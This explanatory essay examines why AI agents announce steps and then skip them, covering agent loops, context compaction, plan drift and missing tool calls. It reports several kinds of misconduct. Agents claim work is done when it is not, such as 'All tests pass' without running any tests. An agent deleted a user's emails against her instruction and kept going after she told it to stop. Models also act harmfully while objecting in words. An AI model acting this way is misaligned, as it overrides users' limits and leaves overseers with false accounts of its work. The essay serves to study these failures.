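# Why AI agents announce steps they then skip, and how stated plans can be made binding or disclosed in advance

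## What an agent's stated intention is, and the ways it can fail

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop where it can use software tools, such as a file editor or a web search, and see the results. People use agents to repair and extend code, answer customers, and search documents. As it works, an agent also tells the user what it intends to do. It may name the file it will open next, set out a plan of several steps, or offer to come back to a matter tomorrow. Any such statement is a stated intention. Agents often do what they said they would, but sometimes they stop before finishing, do something else, or turn out never to have had the means to do it.

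Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a billing program that rejects 29 February as a date. The agent replies, "I will fix the bug, run the tests and update the documentation." It finds a faulty leap-year check, changes one line, writes "I've corrected the leap-year check in dates.py," and stops. It has not run the tests or opened the documentation, and its closing message mentions neither.

### From sentence to action

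Two pieces of software, a model and a harness, produced that exchange. The model takes in text and produces text. The harness is the program around the model. It recognises and runs the model's tool calls, which are structured requests such as one to open a named file. It also keeps the record of the conversation, and it ends the loop when the model stops making tool calls or reaches a limit the developer set. In the example, the model made two tool calls, one to read the file and one to edit it.

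Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request along with its instructions. The model returns either a tool call or a final message. If it returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the text and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model produces a message with no tool call in it, and control goes back to the user. Everything from the user's message to that point is one turn. (Usage varies. Anthropic, in the documentation for its own agent software, uses "turn" for a single pass through the loop, and so counts four turns in a short job of repairing failing tests that Bolin would count as one.)

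Each query includes the request, the agent's earlier messages, and the tool calls with their results. When this record approaches the limit of the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle in one query, the harness may replace older parts with a summary. The agent's announcement exists only in this record unless the harness keeps a separate copy.

The pattern of reasoning in words, taking an action, reading the result and repeating goes back to Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, and engineers still call it a ReAct loop. The paper's notation makes plain what a stated intention can and cannot do. Let *A* be the set of actions that affect the environment and *L* the space of language. A ReAct agent chooses its next output from the union of the two, *A* ∪ *L*. An output from *L*, which the paper names a thought, leaves the environment as it was and brings back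 no observation. Its one effect is to lengthen the context:

*c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *â*ₜ)

Here *c*ₜ is everything in the record so far and *â*ₜ is the new thought. The model then produces its next output from the longer context.

The statement "I will run the tests" belongs to *L*, while running them belongs to *A*. The statement can make the tool call more likely because it becomes part of the model's input, and thoughts of this kind do help. With PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, an agent that wrote thoughts answered 27.4% of the questions in HotpotQA, a test that requires combining several Wikipedia passages, against 25.7% for an agent that only acted. But in the formula, the statement is only one of many pieces of text that condition the next output, and if no tool call follows, the tests don't run.

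An ordinary harness doesn't detect the omission either. GitHub, whose Copilot agent has the same design, describes its harness as purely mechanical: it runs the tools the model requests and calls the model again, until the model decides to stop. Its documentation also distinguishes the signal that the agent has stopped processing from the signal that a task is complete. In the billing example, the turn ended because the model wrote a message without a tool call, and no component compared that message with the three steps the agent had announced.

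A turn can also end for reasons outside the model. Anthropic lets developers cap the number of passes through the loop, and in its example of the failing tests, a cap of two would have stopped the agent before it edited anything. An unfinished plan alone therefore does not show why the agent stopped.

### Four kinds of stated intention

The smallest kind of stated intention is narration of the next step, such as "let me check the log", normally followed by a call that opens the log. Developers train models to narrate this way. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* describes short messages that the model sends along with its tool calls to keep the user oriented. OpenAI tuned GPT-5.3-Codex to open with an acknowledgement and a plan of a sentence or two, then aim for an update every one to three execution steps, covering results so far and what comes next. A long session in that style contains many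 stated intentions, most of them small.

A declared plan is a stated intention of several steps, which the agent writes before it acts, like the sentence in the billing example. Some harnesses also offer a tool for writing these plans. Codex has one that holds a list of steps, each with the status "pending", "in progress" or "completed". The model sets the statuses itself, and calling the tool changes only the list, so an agent can mark a test run "completed" without having run the tests. An instructed plan is one that a developer or user writes and gives to the agent, so departing from it is disobedient as well as inconsistent.

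It is not always clear which text is the agent's plan. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 recorded sessions of developers working with coding agents. In 535 of them, the agent produced both a task list and a prose plan, and the two agreed poorly, scoring 0.275 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. Agents tend to write the task list early, in the terms of the user's request. The prose plan usually comes after the agent has read some code and covers the next few steps in more detail, so an agent can follow one plan and depart from the other.

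A promise to do work after the turn ends is a separate kind of stated intention. Suppose the billing agent had added, "I'll check tonight that the nightly run accepts the date." Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, study promises whose trigger is a time, an outside event, a later session or an unspecified "later". They report separately on promises that wait for the user's next message, such as an offer to review a file once the user sends it, because that message will start the agent again. Tonight's check doesn't wait for a message, so it can happen only if the agent has a scheduler or some other way to run without one.

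Finally, an agent may agree to a procedure, such as "I'll ask before I change anything outside the billing folder," or tell the other players in a game or negotiation what it will do in the next round. Tang and colleagues point to research on agents that accept process instructions and then break them, and on models that break public promises when they benefit from doing so. No single tool call fulfils an agreement to ask first. One unapproved edit breaks it, so an observer has to read the whole record to know that the agent kept it.

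### Six outcomes

The record of tool calls and what the agent later tells the user together show what became of a stated intention. The table lists the six possibilities for one step from the example, "update the documentation".

| Outcome | What happens to the step |
|---|---|
| Kept | The agent edits the documentation before the turn ends. |
| Revised and announced | The agent finds that the documentation does not mention date rules, tells the user so, and leaves it as it is. |
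| Silently abandoned | The turn ends with the documentation untouched, and the agent does not mention it. |
| Replaced by another task | The agent reorganises the date-handling file instead and does not return to the documentation. |
| Impossible from the start | The documentation sits on a website that none of the agent's tools can reach. |
| Reported as done though not done | The closing message claims updated documentation, but no tool call changed it. |

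In the billing example, the agent made the edit it had announced but skipped the other two steps without saying so. The changed line is on record, but without a test run nobody knows whether it fixed the fault.

*When Agents Look the Same* (2026), a comparison of how different models use tools, sorts what follows an announced call into four categories: a call that matches the announcement, a call to a different tool, a call to the right tool with different values, and an omission. An omission counts only if the announced call never comes in the entire turn, so an agent that announces a search, reasons further, makes another call and then searches has done nothing wrong. Silent abandonment of a step within the turn can therefore be identified only when the turn ends. A call to a different tool is replacement on the smallest scale, and it is visible as soon as the wrong call appears.

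A stated intention can also be impossible to carry out from the moment the agent states it. Tang and colleagues call a promise of action after the turn an empty commitment if nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry it out. If such an agent promises a reminder for tomorrow, an observer can already tell from its configuration that the reminder will not arrive. They distinguish this from an unanchored promise, which the agent could have kept by calling a tool during the same turn. For example, an agent makes an unanchored promise when it has a reminder tool and says "I'll remind you at nine" but does not call the tool. Of the six outcomes, this falls under silent abandonment, because the agent could have made the call but ended the turn without making it or telling the user.

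False action claims are about the past, but many begin as stated intentions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe an agent that reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it had only read files and searched the test code, without ever starting a test program. If the billing agent had ended with the same words, it would have both skipped the test run and misreported it. Tang and colleagues give the false claim precedence when they label such a response, with good reason, because a user who reads that the tests passed has little reason to ask about them, while one who hears nothing may still ask.

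### Changed plans and false forecasts

Changing a plan is not in itself a failure. Yao and colleagues designed the ReAct loop so that an agent could adjust its plan when an observation went against it. An agent that could not do this would keep searching a cupboard it had found empty. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) include a planning method that carries out one step, checks the result and revises the remaining steps if necessary. They also point out that an agent may follow its plan and still fail because the plan suited the task badly. A "kept" plan is therefore one the agent followed, whether or not the work was good.

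Some evidence from practice supports worrying less about departures from a plan. In the 2,646 sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could compare a plan with a log, agents abandoned over a quarter of the stated steps on average. But how far an agent strayed from its plan did not predict whether the developer later changed the lines of code it wrote. The odds ratio was 1.00, meaning no association, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.35.

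That finding has limits for cases like the billing example. The comparison sorted every step into one of six broad types, such as reading, writing or executing, so an agent that edited the wrong file would still appear to have done its planned writing. Later changes to the agent's code are also a poor measure of skipped work, because an agent that never touches the documentation leaves no lines there to correct.

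The user needs to hear about the change. OpenAI's guide recommends instructing Codex to review every intention, to-do item or plan it has stated before finishing, and to mark each as done, blocked or cancelled, with a reason for the last two. Under that rule, the billing agent could still have skipped the documentation, but it would have had to write something like "Documentation: cancelled, because it does not cover date formats." The user could then accept the reason or object to it. Long before language models, philosophers and computer scientists built theories of intention and commitment that address when an agent should revise its plan.

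Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) distinguishes expressing an intention from making a prediction, which helps clarify what kind of falsehood an unkept statement is. The same form of words can do either job. "I am going to be sick" is normally a prediction, while "I am going to take a walk" is normally an expression of intention. Evidence that the thing will happen justifies a prediction, whereas reasons for wanting to do it justify an intention. An agent's "I will run the tests" looks like an intention, and the user may find the reasons for it excellent. But a user who plans around the sentence is relying on it as a prediction, so what matters is how often agents that write such sentences then make the tool call, however good the reasons are.

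A prediction about oneself can be false without being a lie. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The billing agent's sentence about the documentation turned out to be false, but nothing in the transcript shows that the agent believed it was false when it wrote it. It is also disputed whether language models have beliefs and intentions in the sense this definition requires. Empty commitments often have a more ordinary explanation. Tang and colleagues observe that deployed models are almost never told whether they will run again after the turn.

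False action claims are closer to lying, because the record that contradicts them is often in the model's context as it writes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich still do not infer intent from the false claims they report, and they allow that the agent may have believed it had reached the state it described. The case for deceit is stronger when a model announces a move to other players and then makes a different one for gain, but an observer would still need evidence that the model already planned to do this when it made the announcement.

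## Why a plan loses its hold during a run

An agent may skip a step it announced for at least five possible reasons, and the evidence for them ranges from controlled experiments to guesswork. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) give the longest list in *From Plan to Action*, a study of SWE-agent, which is a harness for agents that repair code. SWE-agent's standard instructions contain a four-step plan: find the relevant files, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. They suggest that agents depart from this plan because of the model's fine-tuning (later training that adapts a general model to particular work), pressure on the context window, contamination of the training data with the test problems, overfitting to familiar workflows, and optimisation for short-term reward. Their introduction words these as findings, but in the same pages they describe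 their work on root causes as speculation. They tested some of the ideas by changing the plan, but did not change how any model was trained.

### The plan is one input among many

The model chooses its next action based on its whole context, and the plan may be only three lines of that. The rest is file contents, error messages and the model's own later remarks. In the billing example, the newest text after the edit is a report that the edit succeeded. A closing message about the leap-year check follows naturally from that report, even though the plan still lists two more steps.

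That much follows from the design of the loop. What researchers can measure is how quickly the plan's influence shrinks. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, had Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model, write a plan early in each of 80 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. They then replayed the same actions and observations without the exchange in which the model wrote the plan. Before each action, they compared the model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers it computes on the way to its next output:

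contrast = 1 − cos(**h**₁, **h**₂)

Here **h**₁ is the hidden state with the plan exchange in the context and **h**₂ is the state without it. A contrast of zero means the two vectors point the same way, so keeping the exchange makes no difference by this measure. The average contrast fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. A smaller Llama model showed a similar fall, from 0.382 to 0.068.

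This is experimental evidence about the model's internal state, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the plan's content. Removing the exchange also shortens the history and shifts the position of everything after it. The replayed history includes the model's later remarks, which may repeat parts of the plan. The two states may therefore converge because these remarks put the plan's wording in both histories, in which case the plan still influences the model. In 15 tasks with Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model that reasons at length before acting, the contrast instead grew over the run.

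The link between fading contrast and skipped steps is only correlational. In 31 runs that a judging model rated as poorly aligned with their plans, the contrast first fell below 0.05 an average of 4.45 steps before the first judged departure. But a quantity that falls early in most runs will usually fall before a departure whether or not it causes one.

### The context fills up or drops the plan

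A plan can lose influence during a long run even while it remains in the context. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) notes that models use information in the middle of a long context less reliably than information near its ends. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes a related failure in long tasks, which it calls "behavioral state decay", and distinguishes storing information from having it affect the next action. One of its examples of information an agent may need at the right moment is an unfinished subgoal. When Liu and colleagues repeated the plan every five steps, compliance rose clearly for only one of their four models, so distance from the plan is at best part of the explanation.

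The harness can also remove the plan through compaction, which replaces older parts of the record with a summary. In Claude Code and Codex, a model writes that summary, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026). *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the model no longer receives whatever the summary leaves out. A planned step that is left out can then affect the agent's later actions only if the agent finds it again elsewhere, such as in a file.

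In the best-known case, from February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which emails in an inbox she might archive or delete. She told it, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent, which ran on OpenClaw, a harness she had installed on her own computer, began deleting emails in bulk. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot in which she tells it to stop in three messages over three minutes while its commands keep running. She ended the run by killing the processes at the computer. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026). Yue said that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that her instruction was lost in the process.

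Her account fits how such harnesses work. She had given the instruction in the chat, which compaction rewrites, and Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that a rule in the agent's separate memory file would have survived. But this is one user's diagnosis of one run, and leftover instructions to be proactive could instead explain the agent's behavior. Yue said she had deleted all such instructions she could find but may have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

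When Yue asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered the rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. But her question restated the rule, so the agent could have given that answer even if it had lost the original instruction. The loss of an old instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after three new messages telling it to stop. The harness may not have passed them to the model in time, or the model may have received them and continued.

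*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned the incident into an experiment. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, was given tools to list, read and delete emails, and was told to suggest deletions but wait for the user's approval before acting. After 100,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes), the harness compacted the context, and a scripted message such as "continue" restarted the agent without authorising any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

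The summary preserved the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Unapproved deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost the instruction (37%) and 2 of the 25 that kept it (8%). This comparison is correlational, because a summary that drops the instruction may also describe the task differently. One summary, for example, changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails.

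In another condition, Wang and colleagues kept the same summaries and mailbox but restated the instruction in the first message after compaction. Sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13, so the missing instruction caused a good part of the violations. Something else must have caused the remaining 13, because in those sessions the agent had the rule in its newest message.

Loss on this scale is common. In a wider test, the methods that Wang and colleagues evaluated preserved 17% of inserted instructions on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini preserved between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the material. In one set of agent sessions, retention was about 90% for contexts of 10,000 tokens and declined as contexts grew towards 100,000. No method retained more than 28.6% of the 126 constraints taken from GitHub issues that people had written.

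*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions on how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as specifications of what to build. It also reports that forcing compaction barely changed the scores of models with very long context windows, so a developer who looks only at task scores could miss the loss. In the billing example, the leap-year fix is what the user wants built, so it would probably survive a summary. "Run the tests" is closer to an instruction on how to work and may be more likely to be dropped. An agent's own plan may survive more often than a user's prohibition, however, because the model writing the summary is usually told to include the next steps.

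Keeping the plan in context is not enough to keep an agent's success rate from falling when other history is removed. In a separate test, Mehta and Datta compared four ways of handling the context in ALFWorld, with 150 runs of each. Agents with the full history succeeded in 56.7% of runs. Success fell to 22.0% when agents kept only the system prompt and the four most recent messages, and was 20.7% when they also kept the plan. An agent whose plan says to heat the water will struggle to do so if it has lost the record of where it put the kettle. The comparison measured success rather than skipped steps, and the surviving records lack the task-by-task results needed for a proper statistical test.

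### Training has taught a different workflow

A model may also follow a routine learned in training instead of its plan. If it was trained on many examples in which a programmer found the file, changed it and finished, it may do the same even when its plan was to test first. This could happen while the whole plan is still in context, only a few lines earlier.

Liu and colleagues removed the plan to see what the models did by default. Devstral-small, a coding model from Mistral, still went through most of the standard workflow, and GPT-5 mini followed much of it, often without reproducing the bug. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly found the relevant files and patched them, leaving out the reproduction test or the validation. When they restored the plan, both DeepSeek models still tended to skip the reproduction test, as they had without the plan.

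When a reordered plan put the patch before the reproduction test, Devstral-small often wrote the test first anyway. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from finding the files to patching them, as the new plan required, but it had also done so without a plan, so it may have been following habit rather than the plan. A plan can still partly override a habit. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini wrote reproduction tests less consistently under a plan that omitted them than with no plan.

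These experiments give good evidence that models have default workflows that can override an instruction. Training is a reasonable explanation for these defaults, but it is an inference. The four models also differ in size and design, and the study did not compare versions of one model trained on different examples. The models were also told which plan to follow. An agent that writes its own plan may write one closer to its default workflow, which would then override less of the plan.

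Liu and colleagues also suggest contamination as a cause. A model that had seen the solution to a bug during training could write the patch without reproducing the bug, so the plan's second step would serve no purpose. Their main tests used SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real GitHub issues. When they repeated the tests on SWE-bench Pro, whose designers tried to avoid overlap with training data, average compliance fell by 13%. The models may have learned the standard workflow together with the familiar problems. But the newer problems are also harder, and the comparison covered only 31 of them, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

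### Training rewards the result and not the steps

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Suppose the score for the billing task depends only on whether the corrected program passes a set of hidden tests. An attempt that fixes the date check and updates the documentation then gets the same score as one that only fixes the date check, so training doesn't favour making the documentation update the model announced. If the score also penalises long attempts, making the update lowers the score.

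The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Liu and colleagues mention optimisation for short-term reward only as a guess about DeepSeek-R1, and they were trying to explain a different behaviour. After some changes to the plan, the model repeatedly wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, which the harness could not execute, and many runs ended in errors. Short-term reward is also not quite the same as reward for the final result. A model optimised for short-term reward might skip a test because the benefit comes later, while one trained on final results might run that test and skip the documentation, because only the test helps it produce a correct program.

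Developers can easily mistake lost context for an effect of reward. *T1* (2026), a report on training agents that work in a computer terminal, describes a training run in which a configuration error made 98.3% of attempts at a full summary fail, so the harness fell back on a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 steps to 30. A developer who saw only the longer runs might have concluded that the reward encouraged repetition and added a penalty for length, which would still have left the agents without a record of what they had done.

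### Words and actions come apart

The explanations so far assume that something displaces the plan, but a model may also have the relevant information, be able to state it correctly, and still act against it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for this in a setting that removes most of the competing causes. Their agent, running on gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key and unlock a door to reach a goal in a small grid with walls. At each step the model saw the entire grid and whether it held the key, but nothing from earlier steps, so the information could not be lost in a long history or deleted by compaction.

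From the model's internal activations, the team estimated where the model represented itself as being. From its choices, they inferred how much it valued each position. They then defined the belief-action gap as the value lost by taking action *a* instead of the best available one:

*R* = max over *a*′ of E[*g*(*T*(*s*, *a*′))] − E[*g*(*T*(*s*, *a*))]

In this formula, *T*(*s*, *a*) is the position that action *a* leads to from state *s*, *g* is the inferred value of that position, and E averages over the states the model might represent itself as being in. If *R* is zero, the action is the best one given the model's own apparent beliefs and preferences. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to choose immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned in words, so reasoning brought actions closer to beliefs but left a gap. The size of that gap is uncertain because the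 inferred values correctly predicted only 45.2% of the model's choices in situations held back for testing, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves.

The interventions are more informative. In 396 cases, Okcu and colleagues took the opening part of the model's reasoning about one position and inserted it after the description of another. When forced to choose at that point, the model gave the action from the inserted reasoning an average probability of about 0.6 to 0.67, and the action for the actual position 0.13 to 0.17. Adding a single sentence stating that the runner-up was correct changed the model's preferred action every time when it had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or above.

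Direct changes to the model's activations had much less effect. The researchers edited activations at a place in the network where they could read how decided the model was. Pushing these towards a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same as an equally large push in a random direction. Replacing the whole block of activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning worked in at most 20.8% of cases. The negative result covers only the edits they tried, but it shows that finding information inside a model does not prove that the information controls what the model does.

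In these results, fresh text has a strong causal effect on the next action, so a stated plan probably influences what an agent does. But in three reported cases, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked a direction, yet moved that way anyway. It gave the answer in a separate query, so the answer was not in its context when it moved. Three cases can't establish a rate, but they show that a model can make a correct statement and still act contrary to it.

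*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) measured a related failure, in which a model takes a harmful action while refusing or objecting in words. It gave 30 models unethical workplace requests, such as excluding women from a hiring pool, along with ordinary office tools that could carry them out. In 16,822 cases, a model made a substantive tool call, meaning one that could change something and had at least one meaningful argument. A judging model found the failure in 8.57% of those cases. Qwen3-14B, for example, attempted a bribe while objecting that bribery was illegal. In a simulated company, 69.26% of the contradictory cases changed files, records or settings.

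The percentage is a share of substantive calls, and the cases behind it, about 1,440, make up less than 1% of the 194,400 trials. The rate also differs widely between models. Of Llama-4-Scout's 272 substantive calls, 137 fell into this category, compared with 1 of 97 for GPT-4.1. When one of the researchers checked a sample of 83 cases by hand, only two-thirds of those the judge had labelled contradictory deserved the label, though the judge had missed some others. Correcting for both kinds of error raises the estimate to 12.89%, with a 95% interval from 4.89% to 24.08%.

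Bonás and colleagues varied the language, the social pressure and the system prompt, but did not test why the model's text and tool calls disagreed. The judge read the final message together with all the calls in the session, so an objection may have come after the harmful call. The contradiction is also the reverse of a skipped step, in which the model promises an action and omits it. Still, the result shows that text and tool calls can disagree within a single short session, which is evidence against blaming a long context for every such disagreement.

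More reasoning does not always help. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked four models which values should guide advice on personal dilemmas, then had them write the advice. Prompting the models to reason step by step before answering lowered the agreement between stated values and advice in three of the four. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.453 to 0.415, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers suggest, as a plausible explanation, that later training may filter which values reach the final answer. The models in this study made no tool calls.

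### What an experiment could separate

Any such experiment has to begin with the log, because an observer who counts only the calls that ran can't distinguish a step the model tried to take in the wrong format from one it abandoned. When Liu and colleagues removed the reproduction step from the plan, DeepSeek-R1 wrote unusable tool calls in 349 runs.

After that, the easiest causes to separate are a missing plan and an ignored one. A researcher can stop a run just before the step is due, copy it, and restate the plan in only one copy, much as Wang and colleagues did with the email rule. If restating the plan restores the step, the plan was missing or too far back in the context. To tell those two apart, the researcher can leave the plan in its original place and vary the amount of irrelevant text after it. Mehta and Datta list filler text of matching length and shuffled plans as controls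 their study lacked.

To test whether learned workflows cause a model to skip planned steps, a researcher can use a short run with the plan directly above the point where the model acts. The researcher first records what the model does without a plan, then gives it one plan that matches its habits and another that conflicts with them. If the model skips steps mainly under the conflicting plan, habit is the likely cause, since the context is the same length in both cases. Skips under the matching plan would suggest another cause.

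The effect of reward is the hardest to isolate because a finished model reflects all of its training. A model might skip documentation because no score ever depended on it, or because the programmers whose work it learned from skipped it too. Separating these causes would require training two copies of the same model, one rewarded only for working programs and the other also for carrying out the steps it announced. Liu and colleagues propose using compliance with a plan as a training signal but did not train a model that way.

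## Announcing a step and then ending the turn

An agent can skip a step immediately after announcing it. Suppose the billing agent replies "I'll edit dates.py now" but makes no tool call. The turn ends with the file unchanged, and the user, expecting an edit, may wait a while before realising that nothing is running.

### The stopping rule

A model's response can contain text, tool calls or both. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* includes a sample response in which the model writes that it is going to check a live weather service, then calls a weather tool. If the model had stopped after the text, the response would still have been complete and valid. The table follows the billing agent through both versions.

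| Stage | With the call | Without the call |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the model's response | "I'll edit dates.py now." | "I'll edit dates.py now." |
| Tool call in the same response | Replace the leap-year check in dates.py | None |
| What the harness does | Runs the edit, adds the result to the record and queries the model again | Finds no tool call and ends the turn |
| State of the file | Changed | Unchanged |
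| Who has to act next | The model | The user |

The rule already described for Codex is common elsewhere. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), which examines whether agents can report their own progress, quotes the documented rules of several agent frameworks. LangChain's standard agent and Vercel's AI SDK both follow the Codex rule, though Vercel's also stops after 20 steps by default. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the same rule to robots, with the text of the last response serving as the report on the task. According to its documentation, Dify's loop ends only at a condition the developer sets, either a maximum count or an explicit exit step, so an announcement alone would not end it.

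The rule lets the model answer a question, ask for missing information or finish a job without a special command. But it also means that any message without a tool call stops the loop. "I'll edit the file now" therefore has the same effect as "finished", although the user expects work to start. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) first prompts the model to continue if its to-do list has open items, but otherwise it also treats a text-only response without an error as completion.

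If a user is present when an agent stops early, they may only lose a minute and have to ask again, but in an unattended run nobody is there to ask. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) documents a run in which qwen3.7-max, an Alibaba model, was supposed to complete a research task. After about 65 seconds, it had written a hypothesis and the criteria that would falsify it. It then announced that it was stopping, added "Ready for your next instruction" and ended the turn without having run any experiments. The run scored zero.

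### Three causes that look the same to the user

Developers have complained on public forums about missing tool calls. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-4.1 sometimes says “One moment…” / “Hang tight…” but never calls a tool*, a developer with about ten tools describes responses that promise an action and then end. In one, the model wrote that it would look for a way to restore a user's network drive and closed with "One moment please!", but made no call. The problem was intermittent, and two other posters reported it too. In *LLM failling to call edit file tool*, a user of Cursor, an AI code editor, complains of having to ask three or more times before the model makes the edits it said it would make. These anecdotes don't show how common the problem is, because neither thread gives a rate and people whose tools work rarely post about it.

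At least three faults could produce what these users saw. The model may have generated no call. It may have generated a malformed call, such as one with a missing bracket, which the software then discarded or displayed as text. Or the response may have broken off before the call was complete, because it reached the output limit or the connection failed. If there was no call, the harness has nothing to repair. A malformed call needs an error message that the model can respond to, while resending the request may be enough after a dropped connection.

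The log can often show which of these cases occurred. In the GPT-4.1 thread, the API gave the finish reason "stop", which marks a normal ending and suggests that the response wasn't cut off at the output limit. The developer also reproduced the fault in OpenAI's own Playground, so their integration probably didn't cause it. OpenAI's servers could still have dropped a malformed call. The Cursor post has too little detail to favour any of the three explanations.

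*PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of chat assistants with simulated users, checked this more carefully. Its customer-service agents call a tool by writing a bracketed marker on its own line. In one conversation about a returned purchase, the agent announced a look-up or a validation in seven consecutive replies without writing the marker, while the customer complained that they were getting nowhere. A parser that discarded real calls could have produced the same transcript, so *PersonaChatBench* compared the visible replies with the server's count of generated tokens. It found that discarded output could explain at most about 1.6% of calls, so the software rarely lost a call that the model had written.

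### What the counts cover

The same benchmark provides one of the few large counts of conversations without tool calls. Muse Glimmer 30B, an open-weight model from Meta, made no tool call in 660 of its 1,452 customer-service conversations (45.5%). Qwen 3.8 27B had no such conversation, and the other models with comparable records had at most nine each. A gap that wide suggests that the fault depends heavily on the model, or on how well a model handles this marker format. But the 660 may include conversations without a broken announcement, since an agent can also finish a conversation without calling a tool or promising to.

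*The Unreliable Progress Bar* reports a test in which the loop ended at any message without a tool call. In 45.5% of runs, the agent stalled because it wrote text when it should have acted, which handed control to a user who had nothing to add. The percentage matches the earlier one only by coincidence. It measures more directly how often the stopping rule stalls runs, although the text was not necessarily a promise to act.

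Classifying failures after the fact doesn't supply the missing rate either. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) distinguish actions that contradict the agent's reasoning (including actions it never takes) from faulty tool calls and premature termination. If an agent announces an edit but never makes the tool call, the failure could fall under the first or last category. They built their dataset by inserting failures into successful runs, so its proportions reflect their choices rather than how often agents fail on their own.

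None of these sources gives a useful rate for this failure. Such a rate would be the percentage of announcements of an immediate tool call, in ordinary use, that were not followed by the call before the turn ended. It would also need separate figures for each model and harness, and for calls that were absent, malformed or cut off.

### Tools a model needs and does not call

Some researchers have looked inside models to find the point at which an agent fails to make a tool call. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that agents may recognise that they need a tool and still fail to call it. It cites *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about the opposite fault, needless calls.

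Sun and colleagues built 18 kinds of task, each at three levels of difficulty. An easy question might ask for the capital of France, and a hard one for a fact about an invented place that appears only in the tool's documents. They had six Qwen and Llama models answer without tools, and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model got it wrong. They then trained a linear classifier on 900 tasks to predict that label from the model's hidden states just before it began to write. On 2,250 new tasks, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the model. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen task that needs a tool higher than one that doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5.

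With tools available and no special instruction, the models mostly called them too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. The result that bears on missing calls came when Sun and colleagues told the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool, and then to act:

| Model | Calls, default prompt | Calls, reasoning first | Accuracy, default prompt | Accuracy, reasoning first |
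|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4,377 | 0 | 83.1% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,211 | 1,589 | 93.7% | 92.0% |

The smaller Llama-3.1-8B failed in the same way, making two calls across all 2,250 tasks, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. Both Llama models wrote that they would call a tool but never, or almost never, produced a valid call. This is close to the forum complaints, and it happened under an instruction that sounds harmless and that Qwen3-14B handled well. The Llama models may have attempted some calls, though, because a call written in the wrong format doesn't count as valid. When the researchers began the models' responses with a sentence about whether they needed a tool, the models followed it only partly. Forcing the opening characters of the required format restored control over the calls, which suggests that at least part of the problem was switching from prose to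 that format.

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test of need. They ran each question ten times without tools and counted a tool as necessary if the model got any of the ten wrong. They then gave four small Qwen and Llama models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions. The models needed the tool but didn't call it on 3.5% to 39.0% of the arithmetic problems, depending on the model, and on 15.9% to 20.1% of the factual questions. On the arithmetic problems where the model needed the calculator, Llama-3.2-3B failed to call it about three-quarters of the time and Qwen3-8B about a quarter.

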